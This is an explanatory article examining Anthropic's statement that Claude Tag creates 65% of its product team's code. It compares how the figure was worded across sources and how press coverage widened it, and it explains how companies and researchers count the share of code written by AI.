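# Anthropic's statement that Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code

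## Claude Tag and what Anthropic said about it

On 23 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, launched Claude Tag, which puts a shared Claude into a team's Slack group chats. In the launch post, *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), Anthropic gave one number about its own use of the tool: "65% of our product team's code is created by our internal version" of Claude Tag. Anthropic did not say how it measured this or over what period.

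The 65% figure is the share of code that one tool, Claude Tag, creates for Anthropic's product team, the engineers who build its products. It is commonly misreported as the share of all Anthropic's code written by AI. The product team also uses Claude Code, an older Anthropic tool, so the other 35% was not necessarily written by hand. According to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, Anthropic says Claude in all its forms wrote more than 80% of the code merged across the company in May 2026.

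### Slack, pull requests and coding agents

Slack is Salesforce's workplace chat application. Conversations take place in channels, usually one for each team, project or subject, and replies to a message form a thread beneath it. Users bring a colleague into a conversation by typing @ and the colleague's name. They call this tagging, which is where Claude Tag gets its name.

Software companies keep their code in shared codebases, which engineers rarely edit directly. An engineer works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that others can inspect. Automated tests run on it, human or automated reviewers comment and request corrections, and the engineer revises. Someone then either closes the pull request or merges it, which adds its changes to the shared codebase. Engineers also call a merged change "landed". A pull request can be any size, from a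 single spelling correction to ten thousand new lines.

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits, runs and tests code by itself over many steps. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison remembers it as little more than a bullet point in the launch of a model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. He says so in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), his edited transcript of a stage interview with two Anthropic employees, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. Wu recalled that at first she watched every small step the agent took, read each permission request very carefully and often refused. She now hands over far more of the routine implementation, but one engineer still opens a session, describes a task and steers the agent.

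Wu, head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, told Fortune that both tools are "very single-player" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*). Claude Tag instead gives everyone in a Slack channel one shared Claude. Anyone there can write @Claude with a request in ordinary language, watch it work, and continue from where a colleague stopped. Wu gave Willison an example from her own week. She asks Claude Tag for a first version of a new feature and a screen recording of the result, then brings in a designer. The designer adjusts the feature and passes it to an engineer, who finishes and releases it, so several people contribute to the same pull request.

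The tool also keeps a memory for each channel. Shihipar described it as a single markdown file (plain text with light formatting) that all the Claude sessions in that channel share and can add to. If someone writes that Claude should investigate outages but not warnings, that preference applies to the whole team from then on. With permission, Claude Tag can also draw on other channels and data sources.

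A team can give Claude Tag a standing instruction instead of making a request each time. For example, it can tell Claude Tag to watch a channel for bug reports, open a pull request with a fix for each one, and tag the engineer who last worked on that part of the code. Claude Tag then does so for as long as the channel exists. A separate setting, which Anthropic calls "ambient" behaviour, lets it post updates it identifies as useful and follow up on quiet threads without being asked. It can also schedule tasks for itself and work on a project over hours or days, and Anthropic's staff often run many Claudes in parallel.

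System administrators choose the channels, tools, data and codebases that Claude may use. They can set up separate identities, so that a Claude for the sales team shares no information with the Claude for engineering. They can cap spending for the organisation or a single channel, and they get a log of everything Claude has done and who asked for it. Anthropic therefore probably has good records of which pull requests came through its own internal version, though it has not described how it used them to arrive at 65%.

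An Anthropic product video, transcribed in GoTranscript's *How Claude Tag Helps Engineering Teams Ship Faster (Full Transcript)*, shows the intended use. A sales representative tells an employee called Drew that the biggest deals are waiting on one missing feature, scheduled exports. Drew asks Nadia, who owns the feature, and she tags Claude. Claude follows the thread while the group settles the product decisions, then opens the pull request and lands the change. The narrator says Anthropic's staff have worked this way for most of the year. Its engineers had therefore been using the internal version for some months when the company published the 65% figure and customers first saw the product.

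### The launch

Claude Tag launched in beta on 23 June for customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and replaced the Claude in Slack app, and administrators had 30 days to opt in to the move. Wheatley (2026) noted in *Anthropic debuts Claude Tag, a more capable AI teammate* that the earlier integration already answered @Claude messages, and that a mention in a channel could start a full Claude Code session that reported back to the thread. Claude Tag added lasting memory and a shared identity.

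*Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, described the launch as part of Anthropic's push to win business customers, the market where AI companies compete hardest. Nolan noted that the company was heading for a likely stock market listing that year and had just overtaken OpenAI in one index of business adoption, with 34.4% of US firms paying for its services and 32.3% paying for OpenAI's. The 65% figure appeared in a sales announcement, in the paragraph that tells prospective buyers how well the tool works for the people who made it. This setting helps explain why Anthropic didn't define the figure and why the people who repeated it felt free to reword it, but it is no reason to think the figure is false.

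In the launch post, Anthropic attributes the 65% share to "our internal version" of Claude Tag, a qualifier that retellings tend to omit. Anthropic did not say how that version differed from the one on sale, or whether it ran on Opus 4.8 or another model. Customers get a similar product, but their channels, codebases and habits may be nothing like Anthropic's. Wu told Willison that Claude Tag works best where most channels are public, because it can then search all of them for context.

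### Created, merged, landed, opened

Anthropic and its staff have stated the 65% figure in several ways. Wu posted one version on X on launch day, and the aggregator site traeai has the text. She gave a slightly different version on stage on 1 July, and the product video has another.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | Unit and stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2026 | Anthropic, launch post (Anthropic) | "65% of our product team's code is created by our internal version" | code, when written |
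| 23 June 2026 | Cat Wu on X (traeai) | "Our internal version merges 65% of product PRs" | pull requests, when merged |
| 1 July 2026 | Cat Wu on stage (Willison) | "Claude Tag currently lands 65% of our product eng PRs" | pull requests, when merged |
| 2026 | Narrator of the product video (GoTranscript) | "Claude Tag opens 65% of our product pull requests" | pull requests, when opened |

Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, described the 65% as a share of "new code". His wording rules out one reading of the launch post, that Claude Tag had written 65% of the entire product codebase, including code from years before the tool existed.

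The verbs matter because they refer to different stages of a change, and several different percentages can all be honest answers to how much code the tool produces. In an invented example, a team opens 200 pull requests in a month, and Claude Tag opens 130 of them, or 65%. Reviewers reject half of Claude Tag's pull requests and merge the other 65, while they merge 60 of the remaining 70 from the rest of the team. Claude Tag then accounts for 52% of the 125 merged pull requests. If its pull requests are mostly small repairs averaging 40 lines, and the others average 200, it has created about 18% of the merged lines. If those averages were swapped, its share of merged lines would be above 65%.

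It is therefore odd that Anthropic reports exactly 65% at every stage. If Claude Tag opens 65% of pull requests and also lands 65%, its pull requests must pass review at the same rate as the others. That is possible, but more likely there is a single internal statistic that speakers described loosely, with different verbs.

If so, the best guess is that the statistic counts merged pull requests. Of the speakers, Wu is in the best position to know because of her job, and she described it that way twice, about a week apart. The video also counts pull requests. The word "code" appears only in the launch post and in Cherny's remarks. Readers would naturally take it to mean lines, but "created" is a loose but defensible way to tell a general audience that Claude Tag was behind 65% of the changes. The guess could still be wrong, because the launch post is the company's formal statement and Anthropic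 has not said publicly which wording is exact.

Wu's word "merges" is also ambiguous. Merging means accepting a pull request, which someone other than the author can do. Nolan seems to have understood it this way, writing that Claude Tag was "approving and incorporating" 65% of the code changes the product team submits. On that reading, the 65% would be the share of changes that Claude Tag reviewed and accepted, and other people or tools might have written them. In every other version of the statement, including the one Wu gave a week later, Claude Tag produces the changes, so Fortune's paraphrase is probably a misunderstanding. It is an easy one to make because Anthropic does use an automated reviewer on its pull requests.

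The versions also differ on what the 65% is a share of. "Our product team's code" suggests work by the team's members, while "product PRs" suggests changes to the products, whoever asked for them. The difference might matter for Claude Tag because anyone in the channel can ask for a change, whereas with an ordinary tool engineers write nearly all of them. If a product manager or designer tags Claude and a pull request results, it is a product PR, but whether it is also the product team's code depends on who Anthropic counts as the team.

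### What Wu said about the scope

The clearest public statement about what the 65% figure covers came on 1 July 2026 at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for people who build software with AI. The conference lists the session as *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026). When Wu said that Claude Tag landed 65% of "our product eng PRs", Willison asked whether she meant all of Anthropic or just Claude Code. Wu said the figure was "just for our product engineering team" and called it a huge shift that the tool now accounted for more than half of the pull requests. She added that Claude Code was still the best place for the most complex tasks.

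Wu's reply excludes Anthropic staff whose code does not go into a product, such as the researchers who train the models. It is less clear how narrow a group she meant. When Willison published the transcript on 21 July, he summarised the figure as covering the product engineering PRs "for the Claude Code team". That is narrower than what Wu said, but understandable, because he was interviewing people from the Claude Code team, he had offered "just for Claude Code" as one of two choices, and she answered with "our".

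The better reading is that "our product team" means a wider group than the Claude Code team. The launch post, written on behalf of the company, uses that phrase without mentioning Claude Code's engineers. The narrator of the product video introduces the number with "across Anthropic", which would be a strange way to describe a single product's group, although a listener could just as easily take it to mean the whole company. And when Wu was asked whether the figure meant the Claude Code team, she corrected the question instead of saying yes.

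A 65% share would be less surprising if it covered only the engineers who build Claude Code and Claude Tag than if it covered everyone who works on Anthropic's products. Those engineers are about as favourable a group of users as one could find, because they know the tools' weaknesses and can repair whatever gets in their way. Wu said they habitually fix one of their products when it cannot do something they need, instead of looking for another route.

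### How the press retold it

Headlines widened the claim. The full title of The Decoder's *Claude Tag embeds Anthropic's AI in Slack* includes the claim that the tool "already writes 65 percent of internal code", which would mean all the code Anthropic writes for itself. The article's first paragraph correctly limits the figure to the product team's code, but many people see only the headline.

Read literally, the description of *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a podcast episode from the software company Tessl, credits the 65% to Claude Tag's predecessor, evidently Claude Code. The episode, dated 7 July, features the Anthropic engineer Lamis Mukta. According to the description, "Boris" posted a side project on Slack to little reaction. A year later, that project is writing 65% of the product team's code, and Anthropic has just launched "its next evolution: Claude Tag". A line higher on the same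 page credits Claude Tag with writing the majority of Anthropic's product code. Only this second claim agrees with what Anthropic said, though it gives "majority" instead of 65% and refers to Anthropic's product code instead of the product team's code.

None of these slips is large, but together they can lead someone who reads the figure second-hand to believe that Claude Code writes 65% of Anthropic's code. The figure is actually for Claude Tag and covers only the product team's code. Anthropic's own figure for all its code is higher.

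### What Anthropic did not disclose

Anthropic did not specify the period the 65% covers. It wrote "today" in the launch post, and Wu said "currently" and "right now" on stage. The figure could come from one good week or a whole quarter. The choice of period could change the result considerably, because the tool had been in internal use for only part of a year and its share must have started from zero. Wu gave the same figure eight days after the launch, either because the share had held steady or because she was repeating the published number.

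Anthropic has not specified the unit either, beyond the wordings above, or given the size of the team or its output. Without a total, the percentage does not show whether Claude Tag took over work that people used to do or added to it. If engineers merged 100 pull requests a week before the tool arrived and still merge 100 now, while Claude Tag contributes another 186, mostly fixes for small bugs that nobody had found time for, its share is 65% even though engineers write as much as before. If the total had stayed at 100 and Claude Tag produced 65 of them, its share would also be 65%, but the engineers' own output would have fallen from 100 to 35. Wu's remark that engineers no longer need to start Claude Code by hand for every bug report is consistent with both scenarios.

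In Wu's example of a shared session, Claude Tag writes the first version, a designer adjusts it and an engineer finishes it. Anthropic has not explained whether a pull request like that counts wholly for Claude Tag, or what happens when an engineer rewrites most of it before the merge. An engineer might also take over a half-finished change from Slack and complete it in Claude Code, and Anthropic would then have to credit one tool or the other. If Anthropic counts by who opened the pull request, as the wording in the video suggests, Claude Tag gets the credit in all of these cases. That method is easy to apply, but it would credit the tool with some work that people did.

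### Whether the figure has changed since July

Anthropic appears not to have updated the 65% figure. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026), which the company published on 28 August 2026, covers marketing, product operations and legal review. In one example, Claude searched for about 26 minutes and gave an employee a list of about 24 customer accounts that had asked for a certain feature. The piece includes no figure for the share of code Claude Tag creates, and it describes the tool as still in public beta.

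Anthropic's later statistics measure other things. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure concerns a different kind of work and a different role for the model, so it does not show a fall from 65%. In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the company, reported that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It also found that Anthropic was producing more code per person as agents spread through the company. Its key findings give no share for Claude Tag, and one cannot be calculated from hours or output per person.

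## How a share of AI-written code is counted

The AI-written share is the amount of code credited to AI divided by the total amount of code counted. Each company decides what to include in each amount, so two companies whose engineers work the same way could announce very different percentages.

### Lines, characters, commits and pull requests

Programmers most often measure code in lines, which are easy to count, although one line may hold a long formula and the next a single bracket. Characters are a finer unit and suit autocomplete tools, which often finish a line that a person began. A character count can divide that line between the person and the tool instead of crediting all of it to one, as a line count must. A commit is a set of changes that an engineer or an agent saves under a short message, and a pull request contains one or more commits. Counting commits or pull requests gives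 large and small ones the same weight.

Counting pull requests favours whoever makes many small changes, counting lines favours whoever makes large ones, and counting commits favours whoever saves work most often.

In this invented example, a team merges 100 pull requests in a month:

| Source | Pull requests | Lines in each | Total lines | Share of pull requests | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
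| Claude Tag | 65 | 40 | 2,600 | 65% | 19% |
| Claude Code | 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 25% | 74% |
| Written by hand | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 7% |

In this example, the team could truthfully say that Claude Tag creates 65% or 19% of its code, depending on the unit. Claude's total is similar in both units, at 90% of pull requests and 93% of lines, but the unit changes which of the two tools has the larger share. The sizes in the example follow Wu's account to Willison of how staff divide work between the tools, but Anthropic has not published the actual sizes.

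In public code, AI seems to make the larger changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked for traces of AI tools in 2,135 public repositories (codebases with their full history) belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It measured the same code in four ways, and its line counts credited AI with every line of any pull request that carried a trace.

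| Quarter | Pull requests submitted | Pull requests merged | Lines submitted | Lines merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3% | 8.8% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 16.8% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 20.6% |

All of these figures are minimums, because much AI use leaves no trace. For the second quarter of 2026, someone could quote either 16.4% or 22.5%, depending on whether they wanted a low or a high number.

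### How one project can swing a line count

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. Bun was written mostly in a programming language called Zig, with 535,496 lines of Zig code excluding comments. In May 2026 Sumner used Claude Code to translate the Zig code into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that up to 64 Claudes worked at once and that they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year.

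The rewrite was a single pull request with 6,502 commits and over a million added lines. If the invented team above had also merged a million-line pull request from Claude Code, Claude Tag's share of pull requests would have fallen from 65% to 64%. Its share of lines would have fallen from 19% to about 0.3%, while Claude's total share of lines would have risen from 93% to 99.9%.

A project of this size would also change the figure for a much bigger organisation. If a company merges two million lines in a month, 60% of them written by AI, adding a million-line AI rewrite raises the share to 73%, even though nobody has changed how they do the rest of their work.

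The rewrite also makes authorship less clear. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, before language models could help, and he told Claude to keep the Rust version as close to the Zig as possible. The architecture is therefore still human work, but the whole translation counts as Claude's in a tally of new lines. Anthropic has not said whether the rewrite counts towards any of its published percentages.

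### Everything produced, or only what is merged

Much of the code that AI tools write never enters a product. Engineers ask for a script to rename some files or draw a chart, run it once and throw it away. Counting this code usually raises the AI-written share, because these are the jobs people hand to AI most readily. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, roughly estimated the difference in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, before Anthropic published a figure for merged lines. It put AI's share of Anthropic's merged lines at about 50%, but thought the share of all useful code, including scripts that run only once, was probably closer to 90%.

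The difference between submitted and merged code is smaller. In the repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, AI's share of merged pull requests was below its share of submitted ones in every quarter, but by spring 2026 the gap was under half a percentage point. Amplifying, a site that tracks the use of AI coding tools, found in autumn 2026 that 91.4% of Claude's pull requests in public GitHub repositories were merged.

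If that rate also held inside Anthropic, the ambiguity between "opens" and "lands" could change the 65% only slightly. Suppose Claude Tag opened 65% of the pull requests, and reviewers merged 91.4% of those and all of the others. Claude Tag would then have 63% of the merged pull requests. Anthropic's own merge rates could be different.

### Whose code, and when

A company can report a higher share by choosing a team that uses AI heavily. According to Redwood, AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on some Anthropic teams when the average across the company was about 50%. Even when every team is included, the share depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one team merges 10 pull requests, 9 of them from AI, and another merges 90, with 27 from AI. The average of the two teams' shares is 60%, but AI made 36% of all the pull requests.

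While AI use is growing, a short, recent period gives a higher figure than a long one. In the table from Bodkin and colleagues, AI's share of submitted pull requests rose more than fivefold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. A company with similar growth could report a figure well above its average for the year by counting only the latest quarter or week.

A share of new code is also different from a share of the whole codebase. Old code stays until someone replaces it, so in an old codebase the AI-written share of all code lags far behind the AI-written share of this month's changes. A complete rewrite like Bun's is the exception, since it replaces the old code all at once.

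### Mixed authorship and generated files

Engineers often edit AI-written code before they merge it. The loosest rule counts any code the AI touched, and the strictest counts only AI-written lines that nobody has altered. Anthropic uses a rule between these extremes in the analytics it provides to Claude Code customers. Code still counts as Claude's after light editing, but not if the engineer's version differs by more than 20%.

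A simple count of added lines can also credit an AI tool with a person's work. Pull requests show a changed line as one line removed and one added. If an agent renames a variable that appears in 300 lines of an engineer's code, the agent is credited with 300 lines, even though the engineer wrote nearly everything in them. An engineer who deletes 500 lines that the product no longer needs gets no credit under the same count.

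Other files are generated automatically. Package managers, for example, write long "lock files" that record the exact version of every outside component, and other programs generate code from a short specification. Suppose a month's merged code consists of 800 lines from Claude, 100 from people and 100 from such programs. Claude's share is 80% if the company keeps the generated lines in the total, 89% if it leaves them out, and 90% if it credits them to Claude because Claude ran the program. Anthropic's customer analytics exclude these files. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says in a footnote that the company-wide figure includes auto-generated code in the part not credited to Claude.

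### Attribution from a company's own records

A company can log what its AI tools write and compare the log with what its engineers merge. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code's analytics do this. When someone merges a pull request, the software extracts the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it. It then looks for matches between the added lines and Claude's output, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. Empty lines and lines containing only brackets do not count.

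Anthropic calls the results a deliberate underestimate, which is probably right for lines of code. The method misses code from a session more than 21 days before the merge, code that engineers reworked heavily, and code they wrote with Claude through a third-party tool. It may also credit Claude with some lines that engineers wrote, because short, common lines look the same whoever typed them.

The percentage of pull requests is a much less conservative measure. A pull request counts if it contains even one line from Claude Code, even if a person wrote the other 500. A team could therefore reach 100% of pull requests while Claude wrote a small fraction of the lines. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* accurately describes this code as made "with Claude Code assistance", which is a much weaker claim than "written by Claude". The documentation covers Claude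 Code, not Claude Tag, so Anthropic may have counted the 65% differently.

Accepted suggestions are easier to count but less informative. Many coding tools record how many lines a user accepted, but Anthropic's version of this count does not subtract lines deleted later. *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from the engineering analytics company Swarmia, warns that an engineer might accept 200 lines from Claude Code while making a 10-line pull request. Comparing accepted lines with merged lines would then greatly exaggerate AI's share of the code.

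Acceptance also means less than it did when people checked each suggestion. Shihipar told Willison that he could no longer remember pressing the button to allow an edit. Bodkin and colleagues quote Google's description of its new code as AI-generated and "approved by engineers". That approval could be acceptance of this kind or a full review before merging.

The acceptance rate is the share of an AI tool's suggestions that engineers accept, which is different from the share of their code that the tool writes. If engineers accept 90% of its suggestions, the tool may still have written very little of their code, because it may have made very few suggestions.

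### Attribution from public traces

Researchers outside a company have to rely on what they can see in the code and its history. Some agents label their commits. Claude Code, for instance, can add a line that names Claude as co-author. These labels are easy to count and are usually good evidence that an agent took part, but a missing label is only weak evidence that no agent did.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) measured how much a search for only one kind of trace left by AI agents can miss. They searched an archive of more than 180 million public repositories for four kinds of trace: commits from an agent's own account, text in commit messages, tool names attached to a developer's name, and configuration files that tell an agent how to behave. They labelled 495 examples by hand to check the results.

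By October 2025, the archive held 850,157 commits whose author account or commit message showed signs of Claude Code. A search for only Claude's own account found 28,154 of them, about one in thirty. The larger number is still a minimum, because engineers can commit Claude's work without labeling it.

The results also depended on whether the researchers counted commits or pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared their counts with a separate collection of pull requests by agents. OpenAI's agent, Codex, had 814,522 pull requests in that collection but only 843 labelled commits in the archive, so a count of commits alone would have suggested that hardly anybody used it. Claude Code had more labelled commits than pull requests, of which there were 5,137. One cause of the mismatch is the "squash merge", a common practice in which a team combines all the commits of a pull request into one,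 which can remove the agent's signature.

Labels can also produce false positives. In the October 2025 data, all 92 account matches that the two researchers checked were correct, but only 75% of the matches based on message text were. The rate for message text rose to about 90% in the April 2026 data. Searching for "Claude" as an author's name turned up real people called Claude. Of 146 correct matches from message text, 7 were commits that a person had written with an agent as co-author, so a label shows that an agent contributed to the code, not that it wrote all of it.

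The alternative is to judge code by its style. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of Python functions (small, self-contained blocks of code). They took human-written functions, mostly from 2018, had one language model describe each in English, and had a second write a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rated the AI's as more likely to be AI-written 96.4% of the time. The researchers applied it to 31 million functions from public projects and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions by US developers in December 2024.

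Bodkin and colleagues, who relied on traces, found AI in only 3% of pull requests a year later. The two teams studied different code and developers, but the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. A classifier can detect a function pasted in from a chatbot, which a search for agents' signatures would miss. Bodkin and colleagues found no AI in early 2024, though they point out that programmers were already using chatbots and autocomplete by then.

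Classifier errors can overstate the share of AI-written code when there is little of it and understate the share when there is a lot. If *s* is the true AI-written share, *h* the fraction of AI code that the classifier catches and *f* the fraction of human code that it flags by mistake, the measured share is *sh* + (1 − *s*)*f*. For a classifier that catches 90% of AI code and wrongly flags 5% of human code, the measured share is 5% when the true share is zero, about 30% when the true share is 30%, and 81.5% when the true share is 90%.

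Detectors can also become less accurate as models change. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran existing detectors on eight active public projects. It had no record of whether people or AI had written the code, and the results depended on the threshold for calling code AI-written. The share of code flagged fell between 2021 and 2025, even though programmers' use of AI rose sharply over that period. The more likely explanation is that the detectors flagged a lot of human code in the early years and missed more AI code as models improved, not that AI wrote less.

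None of these public methods can test the 65% figure directly, because outsiders cannot search the private code and pull requests behind it.

### Questions to put to any such claim

- Is the unit lines, characters, commits or pull requests, and how much AI code must a pull request contain before it counts?
- Does the total include everything the tools produced, or only merged code?
- Which teams and codebases does it cover, and between which dates?
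- Who gets the credit when a person rewrites AI code, or an AI tool edits a person's?
- Do auto-generated files count for AI, against it or not at all?
- How did the company identify the AI's code, and what does that method miss?
- How much code is there in total, and did one large project supply most of it?

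## Anthropic's other figures for code written by Claude

Anthropic and its staff have given many other figures for AI-written code, none of them specific to Claude Tag. They range from 70% to 100%, mostly because the speakers were counting different things. The main ones are:

| Date | Speaker | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | 90% within three to six months | "the code" (a forecast, with no company or unit) |
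| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% | code on "many teams" at Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny | 100% | his own code |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70 to 90% | code across the company |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | about 90% | the code of Claude Code itself |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | more than 80% | lines merged across the company in May |
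| October and November 2026 | Anthropic | more than 90% | code contributions across the company in September |

### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In an interview in March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He said that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it, but that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and how to design it. He did not specify what unit he was using or whose code he meant. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, later collected the exact wording of this and Amodei's other statements on the subject.

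The six-month forecast period ended in September 2025. Early that month, *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*, an article by Palazzolo and Drew in The Information, treated the forecast as a miss. Amodei said the same month that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought he had been wrong because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. Engineers can have plenty to do when AI writes most of the code, so keeping them does not show that the forecast was wrong. But the low end of his range was still below the 90% he had forecast.

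In October, Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, the owner of Slack, interviewed Amodei. Amodei recalled the forecast and said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei said this was the case on "many teams" but "not uniformly". News articles reported the first answer and so presented a claim about some of Anthropic's teams as one about the whole company.

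### Greenblatt's check

Greenblatt published his assessment that October, a little over seven months after the forecast. His five sources were three statements by Amodei, an Anthropic employee's claim at a conference called The Curve that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, and private discussions with Anthropic employees. Only the private discussions are likely to have given him a company-wide average, so his estimate depends mainly on people he does not name.

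Before judging the forecast, he decided which code should count. He read the forecast charitably, as being about Anthropic alone. He counted code from the kind of work that employees do or might have done, probably measured by what they commit to the company's codebases. He excluded code that models produce during their own training, synthetic training data, and probably scripts that nobody merges. Code counted even if no person would otherwise have written it, so if cheap AI labour led Anthropic to build far more web pages for viewing experiment results, he counted those pages.

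By that definition, his estimate of about 50% of merged lines was well below the forecast, and only a minority of teams had reached 90%. He concluded that the forecast had not come true.

Counting throwaway scripts can raise that 50% to the figure closer to 90% that Greenblatt thought likely for all useful code. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code, half of them written by AI, and its staff also have AI write 4,000 lines of scripts that they run once and delete. AI then wrote 4,500 of the 5,000 lines, or 90%, but still 50% of the merged code. Greenblatt would have accepted the broader measure if the speaker had made clear he was using it, but he guessed that most listeners took Amodei to mean something closer to merged code.

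Greenblatt also criticised how Amodei handled the result. Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his forecast was right and that AI was advancing quickly, and his correction to "many teams" was easy to miss. Greenblatt advised readers not to trust Amodei's offhand statements much, even on a question as simple as this one. He also doubted that a 90% share would even double engineers' productivity. But he said in Amodei's defence that people often repeated the twelve-month prediction without its "may".

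Greenblatt wrote that if Anthropic thought the share mattered, it should publish the number in a more credible document and specify what the number included and how Anthropic measured it. He suggested a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. He said he believed precise claims in system cards because Anthropic has more ways of catching falsehoods there than in an interview.

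### Three figures in January 2026

The next figures were no better defined. In late January, Cherny posted on X that AI wrote 100% of his code and that he had written none himself for more than two months. Fortune reported this in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026), along with two wider figures from Anthropic: 70 to 90% of code across the whole company, and about 90% of the code for Claude Code itself.

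All three figures can be true, because one engineer and one product can both be well above the company's average. Cherny's 100% is the least informative about other engineers, since he created the tool. Nolan's article opens with the claim that Anthropic's engineers no longer write the code that powers their products. The company's own range does not support this, because at 70%, nearly a third of the code would still come from somewhere else.

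Amodei had given the same company-wide range four months earlier. A measured share would probably have changed in that time, because Anthropic's coding tools were improving and its output per engineer was rising. The range looks more like a rough estimate that people inside the company were repeating.

### More than 80% of merged lines

On 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which gave the first properly defined figure. They wrote that Claude had authored more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the release of Claude Code in February 2025.

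Their third footnote defines the number as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. "Production" means the code that runs the company's products and systems, as opposed to experiments. The footnote also acknowledges that Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, and explains that it includes scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had drawn the same distinction eight months earlier, when the two measures were much further apart.

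Favaro and Clark call the 80% figure conservative because the software that attributes lines to Claude misses some of Claude's work, and because the lines it does not credit to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand. People therefore did not type all of the remaining 20%.

These two effects could explain the whole difference between 80% and 90%. Suppose the measured share was exactly 80%. If one merged line in nine was auto-generated, Claude wrote 90% of the others. If the software also missed 5% of Claude's lines, an auto-generated share of about 6% would give the same result. Anthropic has not published either quantity.

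The footnote does not cover errors that would inflate Claude's share, such as crediting Claude with a person's code that it only renamed or moved. Sumner's rewrite of Bun could also have inflated the figure, because Claude wrote its million lines in the same month that the figure describes. Anthropic averaged around 2,500 merged changes a day in May, according to an article by its engineers that Willison quotes. At an invented average of 100 lines per change, the month's total would be 7.75 million lines, and adding the rewrite would raise a 78% share to just over 80%. The rewrite probably isn't in the total, because Bun has its own public repository, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

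The starting figure, "low single digits", is probably too low. Before Claude Code, engineers pasted short pieces of code from a chatbot into their editors, and attribution software would have had trouble recognising these as Claude's. Even so, the share certainly rose a great deal after February 2025.

The report contains most of what Greenblatt had asked for. It is an official publication that specifies the figure's unit, month and scope, and lists known gaps. It lacks the exact percentage, the total number of lines, the attribution software's error rate and the rule for counting lines that an engineer has edited. Anthropic published the 65% figure for Claude Tag 19 days later with none of this information.

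Some coverage blurred the distinction between the footnote's two figures. The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline and the measured figure, more than 80% of production code, in the article. TechSpot also put a figure of more than 90% in the headline of its report on remarks by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief. The footnote was meant to explain public estimates of this kind by the company's leaders.

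### More than 90% in the stock-market filings

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the American public, is dated 26 October. The next day, the French trade publication LeMagIT used a figure from it in the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which translates as "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude". The headline is slightly inaccurate because Anthropic's figure is for the company's code, not just the code behind its models.

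Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment added third-quarter results and new text about AI safety. The fullest account of the code figure is Europa Press' Spanish-language article *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). In the agency's translation of the filing, more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September "fueron escritas por Claude" ("were written by Claude").

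"Contributions" could mean lines of code or whole changes, but lines are more likely because the filing then gives the volume of code contributed per engineer. If so, the figure continues the June series, and the share not credited to Claude fell from under 20% to under 10% in four months.

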